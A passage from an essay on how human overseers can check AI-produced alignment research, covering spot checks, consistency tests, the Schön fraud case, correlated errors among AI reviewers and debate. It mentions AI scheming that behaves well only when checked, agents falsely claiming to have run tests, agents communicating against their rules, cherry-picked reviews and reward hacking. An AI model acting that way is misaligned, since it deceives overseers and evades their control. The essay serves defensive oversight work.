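Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it, such as an AI system and its training. He observes that most real evaluation combines the two. A hospital, for instance, looks at a surgeon's training as well as her results. One way to evaluate the process for AI is to study how a system behaves on tasks where people can check the answers well, and use this to predict its behavior on tasks where they can't.

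The mathematics release shows how spot checks and knowledge of how results were produced can support each other. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, so faults in a random sample of those manuscripts are evidence about the rest. They are much weaker evidence about the exceptions, which include an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis. An overseer who knew how each result came about would check the exceptions separately. Zvi reports that the prompt told the model to resolve a problem even if it was open. Such an instruction might tempt a person to claim too much, and an overseer might reasonably expect more false claims from this model than from one allowed to give up.

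Carlsmith is optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or check formally. He is less optimistic about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only judge an argument by thinking hard about it, and he notes that human progress there has been much less clear. He proposes having agents do a great deal of testable work first, including work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

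Carlsmith differs from Bowkis and colleagues mainly over whether good behavior on tasks that overseers can check predicts good behavior on tasks they can't. Carlsmith thinks that studying behavior can be extremely powerful if the AI isn't scheming, meaning that it has no hidden aims. Bowkis and colleagues also set scheming aside but still worry, because an agent without hidden aims can learn from its reviewers' approval which errors they miss. They consider this kind of prediction one of the two leading hopes, but they think nobody yet knows how to make it reliably. If they are right, an overseer can learn little about a system's safety research from its good record on mathematics. And a scheming AI could do honest work wherever it expected a check.

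### When to correct and when to halt

A failed check always justifies correcting the result. Whether it also justifies a halt depends on how surprising the failure is. Suppose that 5% of a program's results are normally faulty, that in a bad period the share rises to 15%, and that the program has a 2% chance of being in a bad period. With 45 perfect checks, an overseer could draw these conclusions:

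| Faults found | Chance in a normal period | Chance in a bad period | Probability of a bad period |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| At least 3 | 39% | 97% | 4.8% |
| At least 6 | 2.4% | 69% | 37% |

If missing a bad period is 20 times as bad as a needless halt, as in the earlier example, the threshold is about 5%. The overseer should expect one fault, which calls for a correction. Three faults put her almost exactly at the threshold, so she could order another 45 checks if the program can wait. Six justify a halt. She can use this table only if she has already estimated the normal share of faults, which is a good reason to start spot checks before anything seems wrong.

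The kind of fault can matter more than the number. Careful people make sign errors. An agent reporting a test it never ran is more worrying, although an overseer should not assume that this is rare either. In Anthropic's sample of Mythos 5's ordinary use, such claims turned up about once in every 55 cases. Some faults should not occur at all. A product that fails Freivalds' test by more than rounding can explain is certainly wrong. If the overseer finds that someone altered the record of an experiment, that single case may be reason enough for her to stop the agents involved until she knows how it happened.

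How much work to halt after an error also depends on what else relies on the result. OpenAI could name the two manuscripts that relied on the one with the sign error, so it could withdraw all three and leave the others in place. The mistake did little harm, because it was a day old and in a public collection where anyone could see the correction. If a company finds that the experiment behind its main safety monitor was wrong, every decision that relied on the monitor is in doubt, and the agents it monitors should stop until staff have retested it or put another safeguard in place.

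An overseer can also hold back a single result without halting the program. OpenAI says its model has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics underlying particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while its fate is decided by five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Withholding a result this way barely disrupts the research program, provided that no other agent uses the result in the meantime.

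If nobody can list the results that depend on a faulty one, the overseer can't limit the halt to those results. She should then stop new work that could build on the faulty result until staff have traced where it was used. The agents' records of which files they read may be enough for that, and the overseer can ask to see them before she needs them, even if she cannot follow the research.

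## Results that contradict simple predictions

An overseer who cannot follow a result may still know something that has to be true if the result is sound. Suppose agents report that a new monitor catches 99% of attempted sabotage in 40 test cases. She can't judge the monitor's design, but before opening the report she could write down three predictions:

- A looser setting, which flags everything the stricter one flags and more, will catch at least as much sabotage.
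- Every catch rate will be a multiple of 2.5%, because one case in 40 is 2.5%.
- The monitor will do worse against sabotage designed to evade it than against crude attempts.

She then checks the report against her predictions. The one about settings follows from logic and the one about percentages from arithmetic, so a report that contradicts either contains an error. Here 99% is impossible, since 39 cases out of 40 make 97.5%. The prediction about evasive sabotage is only an expectation about the world, and it may be wrong. She should write down all three before reading the report, because almost any report contains something odd, and people who have already read it can usually think of an explanation.

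### Answers that cannot all be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed logical checks for AI systems that are better at a task than the people judging them. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. In general, a check pairs a condition *P* on the questions with a condition *Q* on the answers, chosen so that the true answers satisfy *Q* whenever the questions satisfy *P*. A model *f* passes if

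P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The overseer has to understand *P* and *Q* but doesn't need to know any of the true answers.

Chess programs have long been far stronger than people. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Even a beginner knows that rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns or castling doesn't change either side's chances. But in 200,000 random positions without pawns, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%, or about 40 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68%, then at zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

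People doing spot checks would almost never find failures this rare, but a computer can run hundreds of thousands of checks because nobody has to work out who is winning. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did. When the chess engine Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving its rating, failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

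Leela still beats every human player, so a contradiction proves that a particular answer is wrong, not that the system is unfit for its job. An overseer who halted a program at the first contradiction would probably halt every program.

Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models, now long obsolete, as forecasters. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

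| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A world record never gets worse over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Probabilities satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The more capable model was more consistent, and the difference may be larger than it looks in the last row. For the rule about opposites, a pair of answers failed only if its sum was more than 20 percentage points from 100%. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 4 points counted as a failure.

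Their legal test is the closest to what an overseer might need. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made the suspects' criminal records clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first and granted it once the record was worse. An overseer could similarly test an AI system that reviews research by having someone insert an error into a paper and checking that the paper's mark doesn't go up. She could do this without knowing what mark the paper deserves.

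Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, later measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a 60-cent bet on each party. Each bet pays a dollar if its party wins, and at most one party can win, so the trader collects $1.20 and pays out no more than $1. Paleka and Sudhir found that these scores, which are available immediately, correlate with how accurate the forecasters later turn out to be, so consistency is some evidence of quality.

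### Averages that cannot occur

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), an arithmetic check for published psychology that requires only a calculator. It applies when every answer is a whole number, such as a rating from 1 to 7.

Suppose a paper reports that 25 people gave an average rating of 3.47. Whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number, and dividing a whole number by 25 gives a multiple of 0.04. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so no set of ratings could have produced 3.47. This test gets weaker as samples get larger. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so an invented average would fail about three times in four. With 80 people it would fail one time in five, and with 100 or more it would always pass. An overseer can make the test work on larger samples by requiring more decimal places.

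*The GRIM Test* reports a trial of the test on 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. The test could be applied to 71 of them, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible average, including 16 that contained several. The test covers only averages, but according to Allard, Jordan Anaya soon followed it with a similar test for standard deviations.

Most of these errors were probably harmless, since a typo or one person skipping a question can cause one. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence of a serious fault than the test's certainty suggests. If about half of all sound papers fail it, a failure would only double the odds of a serious fault, even if every seriously faulty paper failed too. With the 2% base rate used earlier, the probability would rise to about 4%.

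A failed test should mean more in an automated research program, because agents can have software copy numbers straight from an experiment's output into the report. An overseer could run the test on every table her agents produce and learn how often tables normally fail. If the failure rate then rises from one table in a thousand to one in fifty, something has changed in how the agents make their reports.

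### What untrained people expect

An overseer's general expectations about the world are harder to evaluate, but psychologists have tested such expectations. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology about 27 well-known findings that other teams had since tried to reproduce, 14 of them successfully. Participants read a short description of each study, guessed whether it had replicated and said how confident they were. Some also learned how strong the original statistical evidence was.

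Participants who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, and those who also saw the evidence were right 67% of the time. Someone who predicted success for every study would have scored 52%. Confident judgments were much more accurate than average. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a summary by the researchers, nine of the ten findings that people trusted most had replicated and none of the four that they doubted most had. Of the 13 on which people were divided, five had replicated and eight had not. Four is a small number, though, and four studies picked at random from the 27 would all have been failures about 4% of the time.

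A newer test is less encouraging. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared 88 beginners with 98 people more experienced in evaluating research. In small groups, participants estimated how likely claims were to replicate, discussed them and revised their estimates. For the 29 claims with reliable replication results, beginners classified 69% correctly and experienced participants 61%. But 19 of the 29 claims held up, so always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time. The correlation between estimates and outcomes was too weak to rule out chance.

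The same paper reviews earlier work in which experts' accuracy varied just as much. Prediction markets, in which researchers bet on outcomes, were right about 73% of 103 findings in four projects, but only 50% in another project. In a study of cancer experiments on mice, experts were right only 30% of the time about whether an effect would reappear.

An overseer could still use a panel of non-specialists to choose which results to check, since their doubt seems to be informative when it is shared and confident. But she should not halt a program because of it. Laypeople are also unusually able to judge social psychology because they have spent their lives watching other people, and they have no comparable experience of training neural networks.

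### Identical noise

In the late 1990s the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. Between 2000 and 2002 he reported that he had made superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors out of organic materials. Garisto's *September 2002* (2022) reports that by 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days. Other physicists tried to reproduce the results, but as of July 2002 no team had succeeded, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

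Many physicists doubted the results, but doubts based only on expectation had little effect. CERN Courier's *Plastic Fantastic* (2010), a review of Eugenie Samuel Reich's book about the case, reports that the Nobel laureate Bob Laughlin repeatedly said the results had to be fraudulent, but colleagues discounted his opinion because they knew him as too skeptical. According to Times Higher Education's *For whom the Bell tolls?*, Paul Solomon of IBM and some colleagues wrote to the journal *Nature* in December 2001 to question the reasoning in one of the papers. Bell Labs' managers heard of problems that autumn and blamed sloppy record-keeping. Failed attempts to reproduce the work might only have meant that the technique was very difficult.

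In the spring of 2002, researchers at Bell Labs noticed that graphs in two of Schön's papers had exactly the same small random wiggles, though the papers described different materials. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and he published a correction. Then Paul McEuen of Cornell University found the same wiggles in a third paper, on another material, and he and Lydia Sohn of Princeton found two more sets of matching curves. In late May the company appointed an outside physicist, Malcolm Beasley, to lead an investigation. It fired Schön four months later.

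Anyone could have seen that the two graphs had the same noise by laying one over the other. Random noise differs every time, so two real experiments will practically never produce the same long series of wiggles. Spotting the match did not require an opinion on whether plastic can superconduct, and Schön could not explain it by saying that his technique was difficult.

Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, sorted the allegations into three classes that roughly match the three kinds of prediction. Some data appeared in more than one place as if they came from different experiments. Some were too precise. Others contradicted known physics. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) gives an example of each:

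- In a paper on a superconducting plastic, two curves for different conditions were identical, except at one point, once the investigators divided one of them by 3.96.
- A manuscript about insulating films contained data so regular that getting them would have taken 5,000 measurements.
- A sample of carbon-60 became superconducting more abruptly than such a thin layer should. Part of the curve turned out to come from an equation.

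The committee that investigated Schön's work at Bell Labs found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. It could not test his claims, because he had deleted nearly all of his raw data and no working devices survived. It relied instead on numbers left in electronic drafts of the papers. An overseer can therefore also predict that a sound result will have raw data behind it, and check this at random while the program is running. Bell Labs afterward required its researchers to archive their computer records and to strike out old entries instead of overwriting them.

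### Why agreement shows little

Schön's results agreed with many predictions because he adjusted his data to fit established theory, as the physicist and historian David Kaiser explains in another review of Reich's book (American Scientist, 2009). Referees unknowingly helped him. When they asked whether he had checked for a particular effect that a real superconductor would show, he learned what a convincing fake would need and sent back the measurement they hoped for.

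An AI system could learn an overseer's checks in the same way, without intending to deceive. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Its strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while its violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Because the model improved on the rule it had been told about but not on reworded questions, its consistency on that rule became a poorer guide to its consistency in general. An overseer should keep her predictions where agents can't read them and avoid training agents on the checks she relies on.

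An honest system can also pass consistency checks without being useful. A forecaster that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question satisfies Bayes' rule and the rules about opposites and rewording, but its answers give no information about which outcomes are more likely.

Failing a simple check can be much stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose that 98% of sound results and 70% of seriously faulty ones pass. A failure is then 15 times as likely for a seriously faulty result as for a sound one, and it raises a 2% probability of a serious fault to 23%. A pass lowers it only to 1.4%. Passing a hundred different checks would be much more reassuring, but only if a fault that escapes one check has a fair chance of being caught by another. An agent that invents plausible data might pass all of them.

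Results that agree too closely can be a warning sign. According to Kaiser, the first serious inquiry into Schön's work began when a specialist noticed that his data followed a bell curve perfectly, with none of the usual scatter. Suppose agents test a monitor five times, each time on 100 new cases, and it catches exactly 90 every time. If its true catch rate is 90%, the counts should typically vary by about 3, and all five would be equal only about once in 7,000 sets of five tests. The agents may have reported one run five times, perhaps because of an ordinary software bug. An overseer can check this by asking for the records of each run.

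### Discoveries that look like errors

Important discoveries also contradict what people expect. The British Psychological Society, discussing Hoogeveen's study, notes that many real discoveries seemed ridiculous at first. A Bell Labs spokesman defended Schön in a similar way, saying that doubts had existed from the beginning but that this was "not uncommon in science when experiments are done and theory doesn't explain the results". If overseers halted every program that surprised them, they would probably stop some of the most valuable research.

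The objection does not apply to checks that rest on logic and arithmetic. A true theory of superconductivity could overturn much of physics, but 25 whole numbers still could not average 3.47. Even a very strange discovery would not explain why two experiments produced identical noise. An overseer who finds copied noise has good reason to stop the agents that produced the result, and any work that builds on it, until somebody has inspected the raw records.

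The objection to judging results by plain expectation is strong, and the sensible response to a surprising result is to check it. Suppose a program produces 50 surprising results and 15 of them are real. Discarding all 50 would lose 15 discoveries, whereas holding each one back until someone has reproduced it would only delay them, provided that the checks work. The delay is worth it if surprising claims are usually wrong, as they tended to be in Hoogeveen's study. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate.

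Reproduction can usually separate a discovery from an error, but it may take many attempts. Suppose a skilled laboratory has a 30% chance of reproducing a real but difficult effect. One failure is weak evidence of an error, because a real effect would produce it 70% of the time. Ten independent laboratories would all fail to reproduce a real effect only about 3% of the time, so ten failures multiply the odds of an error by about 35. But the laboratories that tried to repeat Schön's work were not fully independent. He made his insulating films on one machine at the University of Konstanz, and no other group could make films as good. If they all failed for lack of the right films, ten failures would be little stronger evidence than one.

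Someone else needed to use that machine or watch Schön use it. His senior coauthor, Bertram Batlogg, never did. By the time of the investigation, the machine no longer produced films of the required quality. Much AI research is easier to repeat, because staff can copy the code and data exactly and rerun the experiment on computers that the original agents cannot reach. If the result disappears, the agents have far fewer excuses than Schön had. The largest training runs are an exception, because repeating one costs so much.

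An overseer's expectations can also lead her to doubt a warning she needs to hear, such as an agent's report that a model everyone considered safe has tried to disable its monitor. People tend to scrutinize results they dislike and accept pleasant ones more easily. Kaiser writes that Bell Labs' managers were losing money and staff while Schön produced spectacular results cheaply, and they ignored early warnings about him. An overseer can guard against this bias by deciding in advance how surprising a result has to be before staff must reproduce it, and applying the same standard to good and bad news. While staff check a report of danger, she should restrict the model as if the report were true, since a few days of unnecessary restriction do little harm compared with ignoring a real warning.

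## Disagreement among independent AI systems

An overseer who has no prediction of her own can use one from another AI system. She gives the same piece of research to two or more systems, keeps each from seeing the others' answers, and asks each one whether the work contains a serious fault. She can also have them repeat the same experiment and report the result. Either way, she checks only whether the answers match, which takes no knowledge of the subject.

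If a question has a single right answer and two systems answer it differently, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the systems are right, because both may have made the same mistake, just as the followers of Goldman's guru would always agree with one another. Disagreement is also weaker evidence of error where experts have no agreed standard, as in much safety research, since it may only reflect a difference of opinion.

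An overseer should also run the AI reviewers on machines that cannot communicate with one another. Telling the reviewers not to confer is not enough, because agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests improvised a message board although their rules forbade contact.

### The chance that both reviewers miss

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability *q*. If their misses were independent, both would miss it with probability *q*². Reviewers have correlated errors when they tend to go wrong on the same items, and the correlation *r* measures how strong that tendency is:

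r = (probability that both miss − q²) / (q(1 − q)).

Rearranging gives

probability that both miss = q² + r·q(1 − q).

If two AI reviewers each miss a fraction *q* of faults, and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss a fraction *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*). At *r* = 0 this is *q*², and at *r* = 1 it is *q*, so the second reviewer adds nothing. With *q* = 0.2, the first reviewer misses 200 of 1,000 faults. An independent second reviewer would catch 160 of those, leaving 40 missed by both, while one with *r* = 0.6 would catch only 64, leaving 136.

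Reviewers raise false alarms as well. Suppose that 5% of results are faulty, that each reviewer also flags 10% of sound results by mistake, and that these mistakes have the same correlation. The verdicts then mean the following:

| Verdicts | Probability of a fault if *r* = 0 | Probability of a fault if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the result | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| One passes it, one flags it | 8.6% | 8.6% |
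| Both flag it | 77% | 38% |

When reviewers' errors are correlated, their agreement is weaker evidence, whether they agree that a result is sound or that it is faulty. A split is just as informative as without correlation, because correlation makes splits rarer by the same factor among faulty and sound results. About 19% of results produce a split at *r* = 0, but only 7.5% do at *r* = 0.6. An overseer who sees splits becoming rarer therefore can't tell whether her reviewers have improved or have started to make the same mistakes.

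Adding reviewers may not help. Suppose about 13% of faults lie in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and each reviewer independently misses about 8% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all faults, and any two reviewers both miss 13.6%, as in the example. Three reviewers would all miss 13.1%, and ten would all miss 13.0%. If the reviewers shared no blind spot and each independently missed 20% of faults, ten of them would all miss only about one fault in ten million.

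### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

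Some of this matching may have innocent causes. Models can favor certain answer positions, a wrong option can be tempting, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will seem to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for favored positions and still found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) audited the answer key for a set of rough numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the entries as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that extreme values affect less. A shared mistake matters equally to an overseer whether it came from similar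 training or from a tempting wrong answer, because both reviewers will miss it.

Models might also look more alike as they improve merely because accurate models agree more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

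Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, so Goel and colleagues counted only agreement beyond the level expected by chance. Their measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend.

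Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. An AI company that has one of its models review research by another is therefore using the kind of reviewer most likely to miss the faults.

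These studies used models that are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with trusted labels marking the better answer. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), close to the 0.6 in the example above. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar ratio: with *q* = 0.08 and *r* = 0.56, two judges are both wrong 4.8% of the time, against 0.64% if their errors were independent. Using a different company's model did not help much. Frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

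On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the same three judges averaged only 71% accuracy, and their correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly worse than the average judge.

AI systems also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this affects human forecasters too.

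None of these tasks is the one an overseer cares about, which is finding a fault in a piece of research, and the correlation there could be higher or lower. She can measure it herself by planting known faults. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted faults and both miss the same 14, then

r = (0.14 − 0.04) / 0.16 ≈ 0.63.

She should repeat the test whenever a newer model replaces a reviewer, because newer models may share more mistakes.

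### What a panel is worth

Statisticians express the value of a panel as an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, it is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Judges with an average correlation of *r* are worth at most 1/*r* independent judges, however many there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 290 of those answers (90.9%) were right. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Some of the errors may be matters of opinion,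 because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people disagree about many of these sentences.

Other studies also found little or no gain from voting over the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

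An overseer may gain more from a weak reviewer that makes different mistakes than from a strong one that makes the same ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small models whose weights anyone can download, though the small models were right only 66% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, adjusted for unequal error rates, a frontier judge and a small one would both be wrong about 3.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for two of the three frontier judges. But the frontier judge and the small one would disagree on about 35% of items, and the small one would be wrong in seven out of eight of those cases. Adding the small judge is therefore reasonable if somebody can settle disagreements quickly, but not if each one takes a specialist a day.

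### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 programmers at two universities who each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that the researchers ran every version on a million random test cases, and that versions failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometric calculations, caused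 most of the shared failures.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screen of 200 cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and they occurred across different agents and programming languages.

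Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to an average of 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, and the remaining third failed about 416 times each, slightly more than the average single program. Voting corrected every error when the three programs shared no bug, but it gained almost nothing when two of them shared one. If all the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once.

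Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the reliability of groups of AI-written programs on 224 programming problems. Groups of three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have brought. Groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

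Separate reviewers who work from one ambiguous description can all misread it in the same way. An overseer can reduce this risk by giving one reviewer the original request, another the agents' account of what they did and a third only the raw data, although the reviewers will then disagree more often for trivial reasons.

### Letting the systems argue

When two AI systems disagree, an overseer can have them debate. In the method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides between them. The hope is that a debater will point out a flaw that the judge can recognize but could not have found alone.

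The newest experiment gives some support to this hope for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Human judges chose between two claims before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, which kept initial accuracy low. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single AI system argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Pooling several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

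These are clear improvements, but 57.6% accuracy on a choice between two answers is only a little better than guessing, and an overseer could not approve safety research on that basis. AI judges were much more accurate to begin with, but debate helped them less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

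*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. In its version of debate, one system proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the answer is right. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to show that these differences generally determine whether debate helps.

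Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This helps an overseer, who can check one specific objection far more easily than a long exchange. It also reduces the advantage of a system that is merely good at arguing.

Discussion among reviewers can destroy information. Carro and colleagues found that when similar AI judges deliberated, minorities with the right answer gave way more often than minorities with the wrong answer, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In panels of different models, the effect reversed. In *SLMJury*, no group of small models did better after discussion than its strongest member did alone. An overseer should therefore record every reviewer's verdict before the reviewers see one another's.

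Companies can also use debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training leads to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. But Carro and colleagues cite other work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so a debater trained to win before a particular judge is a poor source of evidence for that judge.

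### AI reviewers of AI research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on work much closer to what an overseer faces. The Princeton-led team took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and as much computing power as the researchers who wrote the papers thought necessary. Those researchers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

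The agents had sought AI reviews of their drafts from a copy that saw only the finished paper and from outside tools. The copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and its last reviews raised many of the faults that the authors later raised. For example, one author complained that the traits under study looked hand-picked, and the AI reviewer had already called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones and usually ended in a "weak reject" where the authors saw a clear rejection.

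An overseer who could not follow either paper would have learned from the AI reviews that both had serious problems. This is encouraging, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it does not show the reviewer is accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. An overseer has to include some good papers to distinguish an accurate reviewer from one that rejects everything. Kirgis and colleagues also knew that an AI had written what they were reviewing, and they acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position on how far AI research can be automated. Repeating one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

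The agents handled disagreement among reviewers badly. One outside review tool was more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports as important context. If agents can choose which reviews to report, the overseer may never learn that the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers should send their verdicts directly to the overseer.

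The AI Scientist, a system that produces machine-learning papers from idea to manuscript, includes another automated reviewer whose accuracy has been measured. The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation* reports that the system's developers compared the reviewer's decisions on past submissions with those of a leading conference. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for 2025 papers, which its training data could not have contained. Random guessing would score 50%. If the reviewer does equally well on both kinds of paper, it is 66/34, or about 1.9, times as likely to reject a 2025 paper that the conference rejected as one that the conference accepted.

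That is a weak signal, although the developers say it is comparable to human reviewers. The conference's decisions are a noisy standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two human committees judged the same submissions to NeurIPS, another leading conference, and disagreed on about a quarter of them. Even a perfect judge of research would often differ from such a committee. Acceptance also differs from soundness, since a conference can reject a correct paper for being dull.

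### What to do with a split verdict

If one reviewer passes a safety experiment and another flags a serious fault, the overseer should first check that both answered the same question from the same files. If they read the instructions differently, the agents that did the research may have misread them too, which is useful to know even if she hasn't settled which reviewer was right.

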